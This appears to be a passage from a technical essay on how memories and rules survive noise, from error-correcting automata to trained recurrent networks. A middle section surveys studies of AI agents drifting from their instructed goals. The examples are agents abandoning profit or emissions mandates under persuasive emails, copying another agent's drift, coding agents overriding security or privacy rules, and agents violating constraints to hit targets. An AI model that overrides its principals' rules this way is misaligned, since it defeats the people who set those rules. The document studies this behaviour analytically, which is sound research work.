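Most of that gain comes from the rewriting. If the seven copies are left alone for 100 steps and vote only at the end, each copy is wrong with probability 43%, and the majority is wrong 36% of the time. Voting and rewriting the copies at every step reduces the risk over the same 100 steps to about 1 in 29,000. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) similarly argues that running two whole computers side by side and comparing them periodically does not help, because faults will probably hit both between comparisons, so correction has to be part of every component.

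This calculation depends on a perfect voter. If the voter errs 1% of the time and its output overwrites all seven copies, a single voting error corrupts all of them. The memory then lasts about 100 steps on average, no longer than one copy would. Maass and Orponen observe that the output of a computation cannot be more reliable than the unit that produces it.

John von Neumann's 1956 design, applied to the seven-copy example, gives each copy its own voter instead of relying on a single one. A voting error then spoils only one copy, and the others outvote it in the next round. The bit is lost only if at least four of the seven voters err in the same step, which again has a probability of about 0.0000003. Reading the bit through one noisy unit at the end still gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, but this error rate is the same at step 10 and step 10,000 because a misreading does not change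 what the copies hold.

*Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes how von Neumann applied the idea to whole circuits of logic gates. Each wire becomes a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each bundle contains a small circuit called the *restoring organ*. If every gate malfunctions with probability below $\varepsilon$, and the fraction of wires carrying the wrong bit is below $5\varepsilon$ when they enter the organ, then that fraction is below $2\varepsilon$ when they leave it. New faults can raise the fraction again before the next organ lowers it.

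This design turns a circuit of $N$ gates into one with on the order of $N \log N$ gates, whose output is wrong with probability at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Increasing the original circuit from a thousand gates to a million therefore only about doubles the number of copies of each gate.

All of this assumes that the faults are temporary and independent. Adding copies doesn't protect against an event that flips all of them at once. If such an event happens every 10,000 steps on average, the bit lasts about 10,000 steps at most.

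### Memories that last longer as they grow

Von Neumann's restoring organ mixes the wires of a bundle at random, which requires long connections. Holding a bit is harder when each component can only check its neighbours. Mathematicians study this problem with *cellular automata*, arrays of identical cells that each update their state from the states of nearby cells.

The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of its neighbourhood, fails on a line of cells. Suppose every cell starts at 0 and, at each step, takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, then flips with a small probability. Eventually the noise creates an island of, for example, ten 1s in a row. Cells inside the island have only 1s around them, so they stay at 1. Only the two ends can move, and they move at random, so the island's length does a random walk. The rule corrects errors in single cells,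 but it doesn't correct the position of the island's ends. As Gács explains, the island eventually shrinks to nothing, but the expected time is infinite, and other islands form in the meantime. The mathematician Lawrence Gray proved that such a line loses the memory of its starting state.

On a two-dimensional grid, a majority vote among a cell and its four neighbours does somewhat better. A square island $n$ cells wide does not shrink without noise, and noise with no bias towards 0 or 1 removes it in about $n^2$ steps. But if the noise is even slightly biased towards 1s, a large enough island of 1s grows.

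Andrei Toom solved the problem by making the vote lopsided. In Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Any island fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at its south-western corner. Each step shortens the triangle's sides by one cell, whatever the island's size, so an island inside a 20-cell triangle is gone in about 20 steps. A little noise slows the shrinking without stopping it, even if every fault produces the island's value. Gács shows a simulation in which an island of 1s shrinks although each cell has a 4% chance of a fault and every fault produces a 1. Simulations suggest that the rule works up to a fault rate of about 6%, though existing proofs guarantee this only for much lower rates.

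Toom proved that with small enough noise, an infinite grid under this rule keeps its initial bit forever even though any cell can go wrong at any step. This refuted a conjecture that an automaton with no forbidden transitions always eventually loses the information it started with. The contraction argument does not apply because the constant $c$ shrinks exponentially with the number of cells and is zero in an infinite grid.

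Under noise, any finite grid eventually loses its stored information. In finite versions of Toom's grid, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a small increase in size can support a much longer task. Peter Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a three-dimensional automaton that can run any computation, and later work by Piotr Berman and Janos Simon improved the estimate of the resources it needs. A computation with $S$ cells and $T$ steps needs on the order of $\log^2(ST)$ copies of each symbol, so raising $ST$ from a thousand to a million takes about four times as many copies.

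A one-dimensional automaton can also hold a bit, but the only known designs are very complicated. Gács's automaton groups cells into blocks, and each block acts as one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. The cells of that automaton also form blocks, and so on. Damage reaches the next level only if roughly two errors occur close together, so an error rate of $\varepsilon$ becomes about $\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a rate of $10^{-3}$ at the first level becomes $10^{-6}$ at the second and $10^{-12}$ at the third.

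For a line of $N$ cells, Gács proves that a stored symbol is wrong at step $t$ with probability less than

$$d\,\varepsilon + t\,\varepsilon^{h(N)}, \qquad h(N) = N^{k/\log\log N},$$

where $d$ and $k$ are constants. The first term is the chance that the cell has a fault at the moment someone reads it, and it doesn't grow with time. The second term covers lasting loss. It does grow with time, but $h(N)$ increases with the number of cells, so a long enough line keeps this term small for any chosen number of steps.

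The cells need a very large number of states, and they must also repair the information that groups them into blocks, since noise damages it too. Correcting errors everywhere is irreversible and produces heat. Gács points out that every cell in a three-dimensional automaton would need its own path for that heat to escape, so nobody could build one to arbitrary size.

### Separate wells and continuous lines

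A memory for a continuous quantity loses precision if it uses separate wells. One such quantity is the eye position that a goldfish's brainstem must hold between eye movements. Brody, Romo and Kepecs (2003), in *Basic mechanisms for graded persistent activity*, picture such a memory as a valley with a perfectly level floor, because any slope along the floor would make some remembered values drift into others.

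Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, proved how steady such a memory can be. Let the variance of the remembered position after time $t$ be $2Dt$, so that $D$ measures how fast it wanders. Let $\tau$ be the neurons' time constant, and let $J$ be the rate at which their spikes carry information about the present position (technically, Fisher information). Then

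$$D \ge \frac{1}{2J\tau^2}.$$

The neurons communicate only through spikes, so the network cannot hold its position more accurately than an ideal observer could estimate it from those spikes. Burak and Fiete add in their *Supporting Text* that tuning the connections can remove steady drift but not random drift.

More neurons help because $D$ is inversely proportional to their number. Quadrupling the neurons halves the effective jolt, which doubles the ratio $r$. The table above shows the effect of raising $r$ from 3 to 6. On a continuous line, the random walk takes 36 steps instead of 9 to spread as far as the margin. With two wells and full restoration, the mean lifetime rises from about 740 steps to a billion.

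A continuous line also needs very accurate connection strengths. In *Model for a robust neural integrator*, Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues use the rule that a memory drifts away over a time roughly equal to the feedback time constant divided by the error in the connection strengths. With a feedback time constant of 0.1 seconds, the longest they consider realistic, a 1% error means the memory drifts away in only about 10 seconds.

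Koulakov and colleagues instead build the memory from units with *hysteresis*, which switch on at one level of input and off only at a lower one. Changes in input between those two levels don't affect the unit. A large set of such units turns the level valley into a row of small wells. In simulations, they changed the connection strengths by 8% in either direction and saw no drift between inputs. Brody and colleagues compare this with digital computers, which store continuous quantities in many two-state circuits.

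Wells make a stored value less precise but more durable, and a modest loss of precision can greatly extend its lifetime. A line 60 jolts long, divided into ten wells, has a margin of 3 jolts in each. Because a marble in an inner well can escape on either side, its mean lifetime with full restoration is about 370 steps. With six wells, the margin rises to 5 jolts and the mean lifetime to about 1.7 million steps. Over a very short delay, the undivided line may still be more accurate, since storing a value in the nearest of six wells immediately introduces an error of up to 5 jolts.

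In *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory*, Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues (2017) treat a continuous memory as a noisy communication channel. They find that the same noisy parts can preserve information substantially better if the brain encodes it suitably before storing it. Even then, their bound on the precision of recall falls as storage time and the number of items increase.

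A two-valued rule loses no precision when it is stored in wells, so it can have the widest margin the system allows. However, a wide margin also makes the rule harder for the user to change. According to Brody and colleagues, moving a two-well system back to its first state takes an input strong enough to push it over the barrier. A well deep enough to protect the rule from 10,000 steps of noise will also keep a faint or garbled message from lifting it, so the signal to change the rule has to be much stronger than that noise.

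## The case that agents drop rules they can still read

Wells and copies can preserve a rule, but an agent also has to act on it. The third view is that recent text, a competing goal or a habit from training can outweigh a rule that is still in the context. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and defines it as a loss of "operational force". If this view is right, failures caused by a competing goal should move the agent towards that goal, whereas noise would push it towards any other behaviour.

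### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested this with a simulated trading job in which an agent manages a fictional firm's portfolio. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its context) tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock suits only one of the two goals. The agent trades one quarter per step, and along the way it receives emails and news articles that argue for the other goal but never order it to switch. Once it drifts, further articles praise the new strategy.

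The drift score compares each run with one without pressure. If the agent normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, and only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

After 30 steps, scores ranged across models from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The more capable Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted furthest from the profit goal. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

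In a harder version of the task, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Even with the emphatic prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer first phases made the drift worse. GPT-4o mini drifted after a first phase of only 16 steps. Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it left a few old stocks unsold.

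Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instruction caused the drift by replacing the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell substantially for nearly every model. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour.

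Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The test also differs from the original task in that an agent that copies nonsense cannot use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum score without pursuing any rival goal.

If copying does matter, a long record can be a hazard even when everything in it is correct. The agent with the backups may have taken 9,000 steps without asking permission. That would be correct if none of them involved deletion, but each step would still be an example of acting without asking that the agent could copy.

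### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with a more explicit prompt and several models from 2025. The models showed practically no drift from the profit goal over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it continue for 10 more steps with a system prompt that still stated the profit goal.

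Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their "thinking" modes, in which they reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited record came from a goal-switching task with a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks.

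Some of this may come from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini also struggled in the pressure test when the prompt did not say explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

In another experiment, which didn't involve a weaker agent, Menon and colleagues had each model work towards profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Sonnet usually switched in thinking mode, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Self-conditioning, in which a model's errors in its context lead to more errors, can't easily explain these failures, because the earlier trades were correct when the model made them. The emails may have contributed, since they always argued against the current goal.

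The size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients first, most models recovered after starting from GPT-4o mini's record. The trading test under pressure also started from a single GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have misled different models.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found similar copying when they switched models partway through more ordinary tasks (shopping, travel planning and web search). In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The smaller model mentioned them more often after inheriting the larger one's history, so an inherited history can also strengthen good habits.

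Across tasks and model pairs, the first model's advantage over the second correlated at 0.93 with the second model's gain from the switch. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the second model's own score, so an unusually low score raises both. The changes in behaviour are more direct evidence of copying. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the copying in both directions, so although compaction can lose a rule, it can also remove a bad example.

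### Rules that conflict with trained values

Training can also give a model preferences that compete with its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had coding agents complete 12 tasks in random order under a rule in the system prompt. In one pair of experiments, the rule told the agent either to reuse a cached login check for speed or to run a fresh check every time for security. Comments in the code argued against whichever rule the agent had. A program then searched the new code for the required pattern. Each model completed ten runs per condition.

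GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule more often as the tasks progressed, and by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift from the security rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted from a rule to export raw user data and from a rule to write test passwords into the code, but largely kept the opposite rules. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and drifted from a privacy rule. In one case, a second model judging the changes noted that Grok had acknowledged the policy in its code comments but overridden it, citing remarks from an "Analytics Lead".

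Grok's case is a clear example of an agent choosing not to obey. Other cases are harder to classify because some of the planted comments read like new orders. One comment, signed as a security review, forbids writing passwords into the file at all. An agent that follows it may have assumed the reviewer was entitled to change the rule. If only the user has that authority, the agent has still failed, but by misjudging who may change the rule rather than by preferring a rival goal.

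A trained habit can outweigh a rule even when nobody argues against the rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports tests of eight formatting rules at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Runs of the same script still differed, so some randomness remained, perhaps in the servers. With no extra material in the context, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, and its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%.

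The paper's explanation, that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, does not fit all the results. Mistral's compliance with the other three prohibitions, including one on the word "however", never fell below 87%, and Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its responses at every depth. Habit may be a better explanation, since models often use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports but can easily avoid "however". Gemma 4 31B still kept all eight rules in every one of these runs, so habit does not always lead a model to break them.

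Performance targets can compete with rules in a similar way. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios and found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own actions unethical, so they could recognise the violation. This doesn't establish that the rule played any part in their reasoning when they acted.

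### Attractors that hold the wrong behaviour

An agent that copies its own bad behaviour seems stuck in a stable pattern. Experiments on loops, in which a model repeatedly reads its own output, suggest that inserted text can move a model out of such a pattern, and does so more often when the model keeps its full history. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o mini in such loops for 30 steps, inserted text partway through and grouped the resulting texts by similarity. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved it out of its original group and left it outside at the end in about 36% of runs. When the loop kept everything, the share was about 50% with 400 tokens and between 75% and 80% with 1,500.

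Unlike a one-time disturbance, inserted text keeps influencing the model for as long as it stays in the record. An agent that persists in the wrong behaviour may therefore be responding to a few paragraphs rather than stuck in a stable state, and deleting those paragraphs could be enough to correct the behaviour.

Conversations between models provide some evidence of real attractors. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a style and content typical of that model. Repeated runs ended with similar style and content, and so did runs in which the models had no side to defend. Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy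 to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

Ko and Geiping's statistical measure of whether models end in separate regions is weaker evidence. It takes the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but two identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2.

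When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, but some GPT models became more supportive of a position that their system prompt had told them to oppose, even though that instruction was still in their context.

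### Drift along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside the model. They recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 characters and answering in their default assistant role. They call the direction given by the difference between the average activity in the two settings the Assistant Axis. According to Anthropic, one end of it is closely associated with helpful, professional human characters.

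Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each kind of topic. The three tested models stayed close to their assistant role when the topic was coding or writing, but all moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate test, the further a model was from its assistant role after one turn, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer on the next, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.52.

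The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This doesn't rule out a random walk, where each position is the previous one plus a new random change, because users also respond to what the model has just written. If the model's position had drifted at random, the user's next message could reflect the new position and so predict the next reply. The difference between topics is better evidence against a random walk, because there is no reason for random drift to be greater in therapy than in coding.

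Lu and colleagues also built a form of restoration, called *activation capping*, which stops the model from moving too far from its assistant role. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at one layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the lowest permitted position along it, then

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The formula raises the position $\langle h, v\rangle$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applied to several layers at once, the cap reduced harmful responses to character-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. But it only corrects movement along $v$, and following a rule like "ask before deleting anything" may not depend on that direction. A coding agent could anonymise data against its instructions and still look like a good assistant by this measure.

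In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find a change of persona in coding work, but in much longer sessions. They copied a real session at 12 points over 9,643 agent steps and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that said it had no preferences after the filler might choose Python after the real session. For 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score for assistant-like answers by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3.

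The change was often present at the first measurement, when a random walk would have had little time to build up. It may not be a failure, because nobody had told the models not to have a favourite language, and the real history made their tool calls more accurate when they continued the same task. In plain chat, however, the history also made them break simple formatting instructions, such as to reply with only a single command.

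### What noise can and cannot explain

A rising failure rate is weak evidence for the third view. An agent that starts by following its rule perfectly can only get worse, whatever the cause. Arike and colleagues' score also counts any improvement over the comparison run as zero, so random variation alone gives a positive average. If the difference between paired runs varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

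The largest scores are much harder to attribute to unbiased noise. An agent that invested its whole budget by choosing randomly between the two groups of stocks would put about half into each, so it would score at most about 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 with the profit goal, so they put less than a tenth of their budget into stocks that suited that goal. Some of the rest may have been cash, since unspent money also counts as drift. The scores for the emissions goal were all below 0.5, and their size alone can't rule out random choices.

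Saebo and colleagues' results allow a similar test for a two-valued rule. GPT-5 mini was wrong in all ten runs by the ninth task. If random flips were equally likely in both directions, an agent that started on the correct side would always have at least a 50% chance of being there later, so ten independent runs would all be wrong at most about once in 1,000 times.

A defender of the noise view can reply that the noise is biased, like the jolts on the tilted track. This accounts for the direction, but then "competing goal" is just another name for the bias. The two views still disagree about whether the agent's state contains the rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini mostly wrote code with fresh login checks whether its rule called for speed or security, so one could hardly tell from the code alone which rule it had received, as the noise view would predict. But the rule was still in the system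 prompt, and the judge model found clear signs of intent in the violations of the speed rule. Saebo and colleagues trust that judge less than their pattern matching, so the evidence of intent is weaker than the evidence of violation.

The third view fits some long tasks better than others. In most of these experiments, the agent faces persistent arguments against its rule or inherits a history of bad behaviour. The agent with the backups has only a full disk and a job to finish, so the workplace scenarios of Li and colleagues are probably the closest match.

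Noise may also matter more when a competing goal pushes an agent toward breaking a rule, because a small random variation could then be enough to make it do so. Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model after the same inherited record, though the stocks and emails also varied. In Kaplanski's loops, pairs of runs with the same prompt and no inserted text ended in different groups about 35% of the time, from sampling alone. A competing goal could therefore make one kind of failure much more likely while chance determines which runs fail.

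## Which trained recurrent networks correct their own errors

A recurrent network has no written record to reread, so its state must carry any information about earlier inputs. This makes it a cleaner test of the noise and correction views than a language-model agent. Omlin and Giles showed that a designer can set a network's weights by hand so that it restores its own state. But most networks are trained, and training may not produce weights that do this.

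### Why a firm memory is hard to learn

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, gave an early reason for doubt. They studied a single neuron that has to remember one bit:

$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's state, $w$ is the weight of its connection to itself, and $h_t$ is the input. The first few inputs set the bit, and all later inputs are noise. If $w$ is above 1, the neuron has a positive and a negative attractor, and the sign of its state stores the bit. Later inputs below a critical size cannot change the sign, however long they continue. Bengio and colleagues call this *latching*. The critical size is about 0.08 when $w = 1.25$ and 0.53 when $w = 2$, so a larger weight protects the bit against larger noise.

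Training works by gradient descent, which estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. To learn that an early input matters, the network needs a measurable link between its state at the start and its state at step $t$. By the chain rule, that link is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_0} = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} w\,(1 - \tanh^2 a_k)$$

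Each factor is the share of a small disturbance that survives one step. Near an attractor, it has to be below 1 for disturbances to die out. But the learning signal is multiplied by the same factors, so it dies out too. With $w = 1.25$, the factor at the attractor is 0.62, and the product over 20 steps is about 0.00007. With $w = 2$, the factor is 0.17 and the product is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. The memory with $w = 2$ withstands inputs nearly seven times as large, but its learning signal is more than a hundred billion times weaker.

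A neuron that has not yet learned to latch has a weak signal for a different reason. It forgets the early input, so that input barely affects the final error.

El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, add that the full gradient is a sum over all earlier steps, dominated by the recent ones. They compare this with probabilistic models that have finitely many states, where repeated multiplication causes the fading Rabin described. The multiplication erases the memory itself in those models, but only the learning signal in a latched neuron.

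Bengio and colleagues found that training the single neuron rarely succeeded when the noise was large, the starting weight small or the sequence long. Their test of sequence length may have mixed failures of training with failures caused by noise. It used a starting weight of 1.25 and noise with a variance of 0.2, so a typical disturbance was about 0.45, far more than the 0.08 such a neuron can reliably withstand. Even a perfectly trained neuron would often have lost the bit. In other tests with milder noise, ordinary gradient descent still did worse on longer sequences. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights instead of following the gradient, performed well on all three test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

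Bengio and colleagues point out that none of this makes learning impossible. If a task has a short version, starting with short sequences helps a lot, because the network can find roughly the right weights while the signal is still strong.

### Training with noise

Noise during training can push a network towards restoring dynamics. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained simple networks of 20 tanh units and added Gaussian noise to each active unit just before the tanh function. Noise hardly changes a unit's output when that output is near −1 or 1, because tanh is almost flat there, so the units had to move towards those values to give steady outputs.

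In a network trained on Tomita 3, a standard test language, only four of the 20 units stayed active, always close to −1 or 1. The network's states formed eight tight clusters, and each input symbol moved every state in a cluster to the same next cluster. The clusters therefore worked as an automaton's states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández merged equivalent clusters, which left five, the smallest number of states that can recognise the language.

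They then tested 20 networks per language on strings of a million characters, although no training string was longer than 100 and training passed the learning signal back through only 25 steps. The noise-trained networks stayed 100% accurate throughout. One of the languages contains the strings that begin with *b* and end with *a*, so the network has to remember the first symbol until the end, just as the agent with the backups has to remember its rule. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. It began to fail after about 300,000 characters on Tomita 3 and much earlier on the language that requires remembering the first symbol.

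Oliva and Lago-Fernández also pushed the states out of their clusters at random. The states returned to the cluster centres within a few steps, which is direct evidence of restoration. But the languages are very simple, and the experiment doesn't show that the same method would work in a large network with many other things to learn.

Building attractors into a network may not be enough unless training encourages the network to use them. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a network with attractor dynamics and an extra training objective outperformed both an ordinary recurrent network and one with the same attractor dynamics but no extra objective.

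### Why an affine update cannot pull a state back

Chung and colleagues proved that networks with affine recurrences, in which the matrix and the added vector depend only on the input, cannot form separate wells, whatever their training.

Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every symbolic state where it was, such as swapping two objects and then swapping them back. (For an agent keeping a rule, almost every single input is of this kind.) Let $c_g$ be the network's hidden state when the symbolic state is $g$. Several affine updates in a row are together still affine, so the whole sequence has the form $F(h) = Ah + b$. If the network tracks perfectly, $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every $g$. Now subtract this equation for one symbolic state from the same equation for another. The vector $b$ cancels, leaving

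$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = F(c_g) - F(c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The matrix therefore leaves the difference between any two symbolic states unchanged, along with every combination of such differences. These are the directions in which an error can turn one symbolic state into another. If the network's state is off by an error $\delta$ in one of them, then

$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + A\delta = c_g + \delta,$$

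and the error is still there, at exactly the same size.

In the simplest case, the marble's two marks are at −1 and 1. An affine update multiplies the marble's position by one number and adds another. The only such update that leaves both marks in place multiplies by 1 and adds 0, which corresponds to the flat track. Two wells require a push to the left in some places and to the right in others, so the update has to depend on where the marble is.

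An affine network can shrink errors by shrinking all differences between its states, but this also brings its symbolic states closer together. Chung and colleagues added a small random error at step 20 in networks trained on one of their tasks and measured how much of it remained. In Mamba, 26% of the error remained at step 60. In an ordinary tanh network, the error fell by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps, and about five millionths of it remained at step 1,000.

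### How long an affine network lasts

An affine network can still work for a while, because its errors start small. Chung and colleagues track its progress towards failure with the ratio

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)}.$$

To compute it, they run the network on 200 sequences and group its hidden states at step $t$ by the correct symbolic state. $R(t)$ is the average distance of a state from the centre of its group, and $M(t)$ is the smallest distance between two centres. Both distances are measured through the *readout*, the part of the network that turns the hidden state into an answer. The margin is half of $M(t)$. When $q(t)$ is below 0.5, the average distance is smaller than the margin, so a state at that distance from its own centre is closer to it than to any other centre. The *crossing time* is the first step at which $q(t)$ reaches 0.5.

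If the network's transitions are slightly wrong in a consistent direction, the errors add up and the crossing time is about

$$T_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{0.5\,M}{\text{drift per step}}.$$

With centres 1 unit apart and a drift of 0.001 per step, the network's state crosses the threshold, 0.5 units away, after 500 steps. If the errors were the same size but random in direction along a line, the spread of the accumulated error would take about 250,000 steps to reach 0.5.

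Chung and colleagues trained 13 kinds of network on three tasks: parity (whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd), $C_6$ (counting modulo 6), and $S_3$ (tracking the order of three objects as inputs rearrange them). Training sequences grew from length 2 to 60, and test sequences went up to 1,000. This table gives the longest tested length at which some of the networks were at least 90% accurate, with one layer and with two. A dash means the network did not complete its training.

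| Network | Update | Parity | $C_6$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh RNN, state-gated RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
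| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |

Both gated RNNs have gates that scale parts of the state up or down, but the state-gated network sets its gates from the input and its own state, while the token-gated network uses only the input. The state-gated network reached 1,000 in every setting.

Parity is a weak test of error correction because an affine network can handle it without removing errors. The network can reflect its state to the opposite side at every 1, which only reverses the sign of any error. Parity also has just two symbolic states, so if states are evenly spaced around a circle, it tolerates an error of almost 90 degrees, compared with less than 30 for $C_6$. A two-valued rule has the same margin as parity and doesn't need to flip at every other input, so an affine network may well hold a rule longer than its results on $C_6$ or $S_3$ suggest.

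The token-gated RNN is a stranger exception. It reached 1,000 on $S_3$ with two layers. Its one-layer version passed at length 500 even though it had multiplied the injected error by about $4 \times 10^{11}$ by that step. The distances between its symbolic states had grown too, so the ratio of error to distance rose much more slowly than the errors. The two-layer result was unreliable. The table shows the best of three random starts, but the average for that setting was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The state-dependent networks reached 1,000 from every start.

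Across 107 affine runs on $S_3$, the logarithm of the crossing time correlated at 0.87 with the logarithm of the longest length passed. Networks typically failed when $q(t)$ was about 1, so the readout kept working somewhat longer than the threshold of 0.5 implies. The correlation is good evidence that the networks failed as their groups of states began to overlap, but weaker evidence about what caused the overlap, since overlapping groups would produce wrong answers whatever the cause. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, most of the spread was at first in directions that do not separate symbolic states, but near failure most of it was in directions that do.

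Chung and colleagues also replaced only the squashing function in the tanh network. The network reached 1,000 on $S_3$ with five functions: tanh, ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), taking the larger of two values, taking the smaller, and sorting values in pairs. It failed with no function at all, and with two functions that rescale the whole state to a standard size, even though these two are not affine. Chung and colleagues suggest that rescaling treats almost all of the important directions alike, so it cannot pull different states towards different centres. It corrects errors only in directions that do not matter for the commitment.

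All of these tasks are small, and 1,000 steps is a tenth of the length of the agent's task with the backups. The theorem assumes perfect tracking, which no trained network achieves. The analysis also does not cover Transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models, because they have no recurrent state to disturb. In the same tests, a small Transformer learned parity and $C_6$ at length 60 but failed at length 100, and it never completed training on $S_3$.

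### An affine network that makes almost no errors

*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) shows that an affine network can stay accurate for much longer than most of those in the table. Howe used a network that updates its state by applying a series of reflections that depend on the input and then adding a vector. After training on sequences of length 32, it was perfect at that length, but at position 512 its median accuracy at tracking one of five rearranged objects was 0.20, no better than guessing. When Howe removed the added vector and retrained the network, median accuracy at position 512 rose to 1.00 on parity and on three tasks with four or five objects.

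This is compatible with the theorem. Reflections keep errors the same size, so the network without the added vector still can't correct them. It succeeds because it makes almost no errors, and Howe's tests added no noise.

Training seems to introduce the errors. When Howe started the full network from a perfect hand-built solution with the added vector set to zero, training made the vector grow, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 0.23 on the five-object task. Howe's interpretation is that training rewards confident answers, which require a larger state, and that the added vector enlarges the state because reflections cannot. Deleting the vector after ordinary training restored accuracy in 18 of 20 networks, but this worked much less often in networks with more reflections per step than the task needed.

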